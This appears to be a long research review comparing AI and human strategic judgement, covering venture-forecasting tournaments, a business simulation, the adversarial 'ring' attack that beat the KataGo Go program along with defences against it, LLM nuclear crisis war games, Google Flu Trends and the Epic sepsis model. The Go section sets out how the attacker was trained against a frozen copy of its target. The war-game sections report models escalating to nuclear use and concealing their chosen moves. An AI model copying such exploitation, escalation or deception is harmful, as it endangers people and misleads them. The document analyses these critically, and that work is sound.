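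Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, is a similar case. In 2008 there was little evidence that many people would pay to stay with strangers, and several investors turned the founders down. The founders thought the main obstacle was trust, and that reviews, profiles and good photographs could overcome it. They went to New York and photographed hosts' flats themselves, and bookings there rose. Those bookings happened only after the founders acted on their theory, so no investor could have found them in earlier records.

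The garrison that jammed its enemy's radios learned about cause and effect in the same way. The proof that robust agents must have learned causal models also fits Felin and Holweg's emphasis on causal reasoning, but it applies to any agent, human or machine.

### Predicting a success and thinking of one

The theory-building argument claims that predictions from past data are wrong about the ventures that matter most, and that a machine could not have thought of those ventures.

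Flight and Airbnb are weak evidence for the forecasting claim, because we remember them for having succeeded. Most beliefs that go against the data are wrong. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was as sure as the Wrights that people could fly, and he had $50,000 from the US War Department. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before theirs flew. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have also held firm beliefs against the data. Suppose experts give each of 1,000 founders' ideas a 1% chance of success, and ten succeed. The experts' forecasts were perfectly calibrated, even though ten successful founders can truthfully say that the experts dismissed them.

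An investment can be worth making even when it will probably fail. If an investor can put $1m into a company that will return either $100m or nothing, the investment is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above 1%. A model's estimate of 2% would therefore support investing. Some decisions that seem to rest on belief against the data may just be sensible bets at long odds.

The claim about options is harder to dismiss, because a forecaster can assess only the options that someone has proposed. But the comparison with language learning doesn't establish it. Children learn from far less text than LLMs do, but that doesn't tell us what a system trained on trillions of words can invent. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites AI systems that design proteins and generate new scientific hypotheses. It also cites Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, who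 found that LLMs beat people at choosing the structurally correct analogy for a strategic problem. Strategists often reason by analogy, but the LLMs in this study chose among analogies that the researchers supplied.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reviews some of the studies in which judges rated business ideas from people and from LLMs. In one, judges rated AI ideas higher in quality than those from a human crowd. In another, evaluators slightly preferred business plans that GPT-3.5, an early LLM, had edited. These ratings can't settle the argument, because Felin and Holweg claim that the best ideas look bad to people who judge by existing evidence. For example, a panel of investors in 2008 might well have given Airbnb a low mark.

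### A tournament of real ventures

Csaszar and colleagues tested forecasting on 30 technology projects from Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards new products. All the projects were American, had a funding goal of at least $10,000, and had launched after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results came in, so no one could have known the answers.

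Each of 19 LLMs compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote an analysis of about 300 words and then named the project it expected to raise more money. The researchers counted each model's choices to rank all the projects. They also recruited 346 managers online, who judged three pairs each, and combined their answers into a single ranking. Finally, three investors ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without any technology. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital.

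The table compares each forecaster's ranking of the projects with the final ranking by funds raised. The last column shows the total raised by the forecaster's top five projects as a share of the total raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
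| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |

(The paper's introduction gives the best investor about 60% of pairs, but its results section reports 67%.)

The evidence that Gemini beat the managers' combined ranking is strong, with a p-value of 0.001 for the difference in correlation. The evidence that it beat the best investor is weaker, with a p-value of 0.063. Csaszar and colleagues count that as significant because they use a threshold of 0.10, but the usual threshold is 0.05. The three investors, whose scores range from 0.04 to 0.45, are also too few to represent their profession, and none was a veteran.

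The conditions were equal in that everyone read the same 500-word summaries, which GPT-5 had written. The summaries left out the product's name, the money raised so far and comments from backers. This made the projects hard to look up, but it also removed the live signals that a real investor would check first. The investors also had to rank all 30 projects directly, a method that Csaszar and colleagues call error-prone when they explain why the models compared pairs. The managers' consent form described accuracy as agreement with the wisdom of the crowd, which may have led some managers to guess what other people would say.

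The last column of the table depends almost entirely on two projects. A ring for controlling a computer raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together 69% of all the money. A forecaster with both in the top five captured at least 78% of the available funds, and one who missed either could capture 66% at most. The managers' ranking had both in its top five, so it beat the best investor on this measure while doing much worse overall. An investor who can back only five companies would be right to prefer the managers' ranking, but two projects are far too few to show that managers are good at spotting outliers.

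Whether a project was a physical product or software also explains much of the order. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The median physical product raised $21,821, and the median software project raised $282. Ranking every physical product above every software project, and ignoring everything else, gives a rank correlation of 0.63, which is higher than any human forecaster's and not far below Gemini's. Because this rule was chosen with the results in view, it needs testing on other projects. Csaszar and colleagues later ran the models on a second set of 26, where the rule scores 0.58, compared with 0.63 for Gemini and 0.69 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

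This is much like what Dawes found with admissions committees and equal weights. The people in the tournament considered each project's market, rivals, team and risks, but a rule with one input would have predicted better. The models may have done well partly because they had learned from accounts of earlier campaigns that apps raise little money from crowdfunding. The managers either lacked this useful knowledge or gave it too little weight, but a company could get most of the benefit from a table of past results.

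### Crowds and hybrids

Csaszar and colleagues also tried combining the forecasts. Giving equal weight to Gemini and the best investor produced a correlation of 0.67, higher than the investor's alone but lower than Gemini's. Averaging all the models, all the humans, or both together also did worse than Gemini. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini produced a correlation of 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which companies add human judgement to a model's forecasts and make them worse.

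However, a company has to choose a model before it can know which will do best, and it could easily choose badly. GPT-5 Mini, which had been close behind Gemini with 0.71, scored only 0.49 on the second set of projects. Averaging protects a company against picking the wrong model, and a comparison with the eventual winner leaves out that benefit. The hybrid also only averaged two finished rankings. The investor never saw Gemini's analysis and couldn't point out a mistake in it, so the result doesn't show how well they would have worked together.

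### Is ranking ventures strategy?

The tournament tested only forecasting, one of the four parts of strategic judgement. The researchers supplied the options and chose the amount raised as the measure of success, and no competitor responded to anyone's choice. Raising money is also not the same as succeeding, since a campaign can collect half a million dollars and never deliver the product.

Forecasting is still a large part of some jobs. Venture funds and corporate acquisition teams screen far more proposals than they can study closely, and a model that ranks 79% of pairs correctly could save them a lot of work. Csaszar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of evaluation and don't claim that machines have beaten people at strategy as they did at chess.

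The tournament is evidence against the view that forecasting new ventures needs a human's theory of why each one will work. It provides little evidence on whether machines can come up with ventures, because 30 teams of founders had already supplied the ideas. It also gives a fairer picture of founders' beliefs than Airbnb does, since the researchers picked the projects before anyone knew the outcomes. Eleven of the 30 projects reached their funding goals, and six raised less than $100.

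### Running a simulated battery company

Allen and McDonald's test covers more of a strategist's work. They had 34 LLMs run a fictional company in Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The company gets about 80% of its revenue from an established battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Sales of the established battery fall from around the fourth year whatever the manager does. Supercapacitors can replace the lost revenue, but only after several years of research spending that cuts profits.

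A run lasts up to eight simulated years. Each year the model received the company's results, customer data and market news, and output 14 numbers for sales forecasts, prices and research budgets. The simulation fires managers who badly miss their sales forecasts or lose money three years in a row. A manager who ignores supercapacitors can make good profits but end up with a shrinking company, while one who moves into them too early runs out of money. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while investing steadily in the new one.

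An LLM might do well at Back Bay Battery by remembering the teaching notes. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. They therefore renamed the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six models could give useful advice about the renamed version. This makes simple recall unlikely, though training may still have influenced the results in other ways.

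The main score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading US business school as a human comparison. They call it imperfect because the students played unsupervised and were taking a course on exactly this kind of problem, which probably helped them.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 2022 and 2023, did much worse than the students. But several newer or more powerful models also scored below the student average, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits from the old battery and neglected the new technology. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all supercapacitor research, citing long lead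 times and a poor fit with current market demand.

The poor results may partly reflect a disagreement about goals. Nobody told the models whether to maximise profit or growth, so a model that chose profit lost points for that choice as well as for its forecasts. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still scored below what the best models had achieved without the instruction, while o3-mini spent too much on supercapacitors and often got fired. Removing firing from the simulation left the pattern much the same, so the unclear goal and the firing rules don't fully explain the poor results.

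A high score also partly measures agreement with the simulation's designers. One of them was Clayton Christensen, known for the theory that successful companies fail because they neglect disruptive technologies. In Back Bay Battery, sustained and well-directed research on the new technology eventually succeeds, but in real industries it often doesn't, and a manager who refuses to fund it is sometimes right. The students had been studying these ideas, so their average may reflect the course as much as their judgement.

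Allen and McDonald connect the newer models' caution to Felin and Holweg's view of AI as backward-looking. But the models that beat the students had also learned from past text, and they balanced the old business with the new one, so learning from the past doesn't inevitably produce caution. Allen and McDonald suggest that the caution may be a side effect of training models to excel at coding, conversation and science, which developers could presumably correct. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the systems that companies can buy now.

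### Managers who consult a model

The tests so far have evaluated models working alone. In companies, a manager usually asks a model for an opinion and then decides, and the evidence is mixed on whether this improves strategic decisions.

Researchers often test whether models agree with experts. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had LLMs compare 60 AI-generated business models in pairs, and later 60 real plans from a university start-up competition. According to Allen and McDonald's summary, single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them across LLMs, roles and prompts produced rankings close to those of human experts. A company could use such a system to get something like an expert panel's opinion cheaply. But Csaszar and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't show that either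 the model or the experts are right. In their tournament, a model that agreed perfectly with the weakest investor would have had almost no predictive power.

Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, compared people's predictions with real outcomes. They showed 348 people with experience of business decisions the pitch videos from two 2023 Kickstarter campaigns, a successful one for a water-filter bottle and a failed one for a charging accessory. The participants listed the pros and cons of each, then chose the one they expected to do better. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and with or without a time limit.

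| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% chose correctly | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Across both rows, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −3 to 18 percentage points, so the chatbot may have made no difference or helped quite a lot.

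The chatbot did change how people thought about the decision. Without a time limit, those using it considered an average of 9.4 kinds of factor, compared with 4.1 for those without it, and paid more attention to matters such as costs and funding. Earlier research had linked a broader view of a venture to better forecasts, so Kanis and colleagues expected accuracy to rise too. The chatbot users also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves.

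The experiment has two large limitations. Everyone judged the same pair of start-ups, so the result could depend on something peculiar to a water bottle and a charger. The researchers also told the chatbot to give pros and cons using only information from the videos, to stop it inventing facts. That kept it from using anything it had learned about which products tend to raise money, which may be an LLM's main advantage here. The experiment tested whether a longer list of considerations helps people forecast, so we don't know how well the chatbot's own prediction would have done.

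Allen and McDonald also describe a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on a range of tasks, but on a business case that required them to make sense of messy company data, those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation. They also finished faster, and their write-ups earned higher marks for quality, so a chief executive reading them would have had little reason to suspect that more of them were wrong. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models might well solve the same case, but they could still give convincing but wrong advice on harder ones.

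### New problems and new strategies

If LLMs could only imitate, they should fail at problems that nobody has solved before. Mathematics competitions offer one test, because they set new problems every year. Allen and McDonald report that OpenAI's o1 solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, up from 13% for GPT-4o, and later systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad itself. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim that learning from past text allows only imitation.

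Whether this ability carries over to strategy seems to depend on the task. In the venture tournament, models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to rank the projects better. Broad factual knowledge and coding ability had no clear relationship with success. In Back Bay Battery, scores initially rose with performance on graduate-level science questions, but this relationship reversed among the newest models. Both patterns come from a couple of dozen models at most, so neither is firm. They are consistent with the idea that better reasoning helps more with judging a venture from a description than with deciding how much to invest in an uncertain technology over several years.

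There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A mathematical problem has fixed rules, and anyone with enough skill can check a proof as soon as it is finished. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. A company entering a new market may get only one attempt, and it has no quick way to check whether its strategy will work.

The Wright brothers' problem was closer to mathematics in this respect, because they could test a wing in a wind tunnel and get an answer the same day. Airbnb's founders could also see fairly quickly whether better photographs brought in more bookings. Where experiments are this quick and easy, software could also propose and test theories. Felin and Holweg's argument is more plausible for commitments that a company can't try out on a small scale, such as building a factory for a product with no customers yet. But human strategists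 can't try those out either, so they have to rely on an untested theory.

To test directly whether people generate better strategies than machines, researchers would have to fund proposals from both and compare the results. The test would have to be very large, because most bold ideas fail. If 1% of the machines' proposals succeeded and 2% of the humans' did, researchers would need to fund about 2,300 proposals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

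## Games and war games: choices against an opponent

Nobody in the Kickstarter tournament was trying to fool the models, but generals and companies in price wars face opponents who may study how they make predictions. An opponent who finds situations that a predictor has little experience with can create them on purpose.

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It breaks even against people who choose at random, so its record looks fine. But someone who notices the habit and always plays paper will win 50% of games and lose 25%. A program that chose each option a third of the time would have no habit to exploit, and game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy limits how badly a player can do on average, whatever the opponent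 does.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Go is far too complex for anyone to calculate its equilibrium strategy. The strongest Go programs learn by playing against themselves (self-play) instead of from human records. KataGo, a free program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores how the game might continue from the most promising moves, and training adjusts the network to match the search and the results of the games. KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo, an older program of the same type that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

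An idealised form of self-play would eventually reach an equilibrium strategy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how close KataGo had come by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained the attacker again.

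The second attack exploits KataGo's errors in evaluating circular groups of stones. A player captures a group by surrounding it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, which KataGo rates as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

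The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game against it, often until one move before it loses the ring of stones. Those estimates may be accurate for ordinary games, where such rings seldom matter, so the weakness barely affects KataGo's average results. But an opponent who knows how to make a ring can try to make one in every game.

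A Go expert on the research team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Others have since used the trick against several more leading programs.

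### Defences against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training against the new version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns to improve over nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, in case the usual type was causing the weakness. More search usually makes an attack less effective, so the win rates below are hard to interpret without the search level.

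| Defender | Search steps per move | Best attacker's win rate at that level |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice still | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

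All three defences failed against newly trained attackers, and most of the successful attacks still used rings. The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, and defending against a fixed attack took little computing, but opponents can change their attacks. An attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing as the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

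Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain the danger to a novice. The variations on the attack look much alike to a human player, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. This is good evidence that a system can outplay every expert on average and still lack a concept that beginners grasp. It doesn't show that people are harder to exploit in general. Nobody can search for a professional's blind spots by playing millions of games against her without her learning from them, so we don't know what such a search would find.

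### From Go to war

In some ways, Go is the easiest game for which to build a robust system. The rules are exact, so a program can play as many realistic games as computing power allows, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. If self-play leaves weaknesses even in Go, a military planner can't assume that more training will remove them from a model used for war games.

A war has no exact rules to simulate, so a designer has to decide, mostly from earlier wars, how often missiles miss, when an army's morale breaks and whether an ally will honour a treaty. A program could play a billion games in such a simulator and become excellent at exploiting the designer's mistakes. Markets are in between, because a stock exchange matches orders by exact rules, but those rules don't determine what other traders will do, and traders may change their behaviour once they notice a pattern in someone's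 trades. Wars and price wars can also leave both sides worse off, and often involve more than two parties, so even a true equilibrium strategy would not give the protection it gives in Go.

However, the attackers in Go could practise against a copy of the system, which enemies in war often can't do. An army can prevent such practice by keeping its software secret, and few enemies would survive thousands of failed attempts in battle. Secrecy is harder with LLMs. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), US national security agencies have begun to use enterprise versions of publicly available models. A rival government could give the public version the same crisis a thousand times and see what it tends to recommend.

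### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

Avi Goldfarb helped develop the economic model, described earlier, in which a forecast is worthless to someone who hasn't worked out the payoffs. He and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply the same idea to war in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), which argues that AI will make the human element in war more important. They start from the standard point that when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Machine learning makes predictions cheaper, so armies will make more of them and will need more of the two things that make predictions useful, good data and clear judgement about what matters.

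War often lacks both plentiful data and clear goals. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether someone can define the goal in advance. Logistics has both, so machines can take over much of it. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, automation is dangerous because a weapon may fire at the wrong target with high confidence. Intelligence work has plenty of data but needs people to decide what is relevant. The essay predicts that people will keep the advantage in strategy and command, which have neither good data nor settled goals.

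Disputed goals matter because they change the action threshold. Suppose a system gives a 90% chance that a vehicle is carrying enemy fighters rather than civilians. A government that considers killing civilians five times as bad as letting the fighters escape has a threshold of 83%, so it should fire. An ally that considers it 20 times as bad has a threshold of 95%, so it should hold back. A better predictor won't settle their disagreement unless it moves the estimate below 83% or above 95%. The enemy can also make the disagreement worse, for instance by parking beside a school.

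Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a capable enemy will change the problem by inventing new tactics, pursuing unexpected aims or corrupting the data. KataGo's opponent also changed the problem, but it had to stay within the rules of Go.

The argument is weak where it moves from "more important" to "better", because scarce and unreliable data make people's forecasts worse too. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish use the fall of Mosul in 2014 to argue that AI can't make up for bad data. US commanders expected Iraqi forces to repel a few thousand ISIS fighters, but the Iraqi figures included "ghost soldiers" who drew half their pay and never reported for duty. An algorithm given those figures would probably have been wrong, as the commanders were.

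Experience doesn't seem to cure overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". An official who feels 90% sure when the real chance is 70% would wrongly fire on the vehicle under the first government's threshold. People can also be deceived, and armies were deceiving each other long before computers existed. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgement is itself a target, and they expect enemies to attack it by spreading disinformation and dividing allies.

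They also concede that machines can take over any judgement that people can specify in advance. In 2020 they were writing mainly about systems that predict. An LLM can now draft a list of options, argue for one and explain how it weighed civilian deaths, though how well it does this needs testing. Even if it did this well, a government might still want elected officials to decide how many deaths an objective is worth, because they answer to voters. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of a war's aims, but it doesn't show that people forecast better than machines or choose better means.

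### Language models in war games

Researchers have tried to test LLMs in war by simulating crises. In an early and much-cited 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five LLMs, all now obsolete. Elbaum and Panter explain that in each game, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another LLM call then described the consequences. The researchers ran each combination of model and opening scenario ten times. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern and, in rare cases, ended in nuclear strikes.

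The result depends partly on how people set up the model. Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful opening scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its randomness setting from the standard level to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and ended its occasional use of nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that, and the score measured only escalation, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

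Rivera's study had no human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts by giving both the same fictional crisis between the US and China, without nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the LLMs' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the LLMs also failed to respond sensibly to differences between their opponents.

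The crisis was fictional, so there is no outcome to show whether the experts chose better than the model. A firm response sometimes starts a war and sometimes deters one, and nobody can say which it would have done here. Unlike a forecasting tournament, which can show that the experts were wrong, a war game can show only that the model and the experts differ.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender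 to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

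Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately, while both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, so these models don't behave like them. The game may explain some of the difference. No one dies in it, and a leader who runs out of time while behind loses, whereas a real leader can often accept a bad settlement and stay in power. Payne's study had no human players, so we can't tell how experts would have behaved under the same rules.

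LLMs look much less warlike when they answer a single question. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models chose from fixed lists of options. The share of escalation answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, nearly all of them threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games gave the models many more chances to use them. At 2% a turn, a 16-turn game would include a nuclear strike about 28% of the time. That is still far below the rates in his table, so the different models, the rivalry or the rules must explain the rest of the gap.

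Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers point out that this may be strategically appropriate, but they can't tell because their scenarios have no correct answers. In other work they cite, some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

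Inconsistency of this kind can count against an adviser even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model recommends a strike in English and restraint in Japanese on identical facts, and one course is clearly better, its advice is wrong in one of the languages. Some unpredictability is useful against an opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a government would want to choose when to be unpredictable rather than have it depend on which language a staff officer typed in. We also don't know how consistent human experts would be, because nobody asked them the same questions five times.

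### Forecasting an opponent who changes

One part of Payne's games does have a right answer. Each model forecast its opponent's next move, and the forecast can be checked against the move the opponent then made. The action scale runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, because the models took account of how their opponents had behaved before.

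The same habit led to some of the worst mistakes in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns and sometimes made threats it did not fully carry out. On the last turn, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, citing this pattern. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted in its reasoning that the empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still forecast a threat.

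This is a concept shift, because the same record of restraint implied something different when the deadline was near. Restraint keeps a crisis manageable while turns remain, but a losing player on the last turn has little reason to hold back. The scenarios stated their deadlines, so the models had the information they needed to anticipate this. GPT-5.2 may not have planned the deception, but its opponents' forecasts would have failed either way.

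A human expert might have spotted the danger, because people who study bargaining know that behaviour often changes in the last round. Researchers could check this by giving experts the same game records, asking them for the probability of each possible next move, and comparing their Brier scores with the models'. The comparison would test the ability to anticipate how others will respond, which is one part of strategic judgement, and nobody would have to decide who played the crisis well. But the opponents would still be LLMs, and skill at predicting GPT-5.2 may not carry over to predicting a president.

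## Deployed models: what happened when the world changed

Predictive models are also used in conditions where past patterns no longer hold, and their errors then cause financial losses or deaths. In several cases, outsiders have measured the size of the errors and tested whether a simpler method would have done better.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the US. The official figure, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and it comes out about a week late. Google's engineers looked through 50 million queries for ones whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures. They chose 45 and fitted a model to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

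Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak in the spring of 2009. Its training data contained only flu that peaks in winter. When choosing search queries for the model, the engineers had discarded some about high school basketball, which matched the flu figures only because both peak in winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, think these matches should have warned the engineers that the model was fitting coincidences.

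Google increased the number of queries to about 160, and the service went from underestimating flu to overestimating it. Its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and in early 2013 its figure was more than double the CDC's. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

The overestimates look like a concept shift, in which the same searches came to imply less illness. One possible reason is that news reports about flu led healthy people to search out of curiosity. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, mention this and compare Google's estimates with some very simple forecasts over more than eight years:

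| Forecast of this week's share of flu visits | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| The CDC's figure for last week | 0.20 |
| A regression on last week's figure, refitted weekly | About 0.20 |
| The figure from a year earlier | 0.73 |

The CDC publishes each week's flu figure on the Friday of the following week, so Google could offer an estimate sooner. But BigDATAwire (2014) quotes Lazer and colleagues' finding that even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google did.

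One recent report can beat a model built on years of data when conditions are changing. Suppose the true share of flu visits is rising by 0.3 points a week and each report has a random error of about 0.2 points. Repeating the latest report as the forecast typically gives an error of about 0.36 points, because the report is a week old and slightly wrong. Averaging the last nine reports removes most of the random error, but the average is then 1.5 points too low because it describes flu as it was five weeks ago. If flu is steady, the average does better, with an error of about 0.07 points compared with 0.2 for the latest report. Older data therefore reduce random error but can add bias, and how much of them to use depends on how fast conditions are changing. Google's model used current searches, but it weighted them according to how searches had related to illness years earlier.

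The result doesn't show that simple models are better in general. *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability. The regression supports this point, since it matched the simple rule's accuracy by also starting from the latest figure. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the CDC's original, uncorrected figures, the regression's error was 0.24 points, compared with 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. Lazer and colleagues calculated that Google could have removed much of its error by combining its search data with recent CDC data.

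*Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* proposes another rule, which assumes that the latest change will continue. In the example above, this rule would remove the bias but more than double the random error, giving a typical error of about 0.45 points. The best simple rule therefore depends on the kind of change. None of these comparisons included forecasts by epidemiologists, so we know that a rule beat the model but not whether an expert would have.

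### The Epic Sepsis Model

Conditions can also change because a model is used in a new place. Epic built a model into the patient-records software it sells to many US hospitals, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A reliable warning would be useful because early treatment saves lives.

Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan the model scored 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with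 sepsis.

The Michigan test also compared the model with doctors. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all the sepsis patients in the test, so the alerts could have led to earlier antibiotics for at most that share.

Michigan's patients and record-keeping differed from those in the training data, but it's hard to say how much of the shortfall this caused. Epic had also identified sepsis from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Some of the shortfall may have come from training the model to predict the wrong thing, which would have caused errors at any hospital.

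According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of this first model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so some matched Epic's figures and at least one was worse than chance. Some of this range may come from whether researchers assess every score the model produces during a patient's stay or only the highest one. Using only the highest score gives a patient who stays three weeks many more chances to get a high score than one who stays two days.

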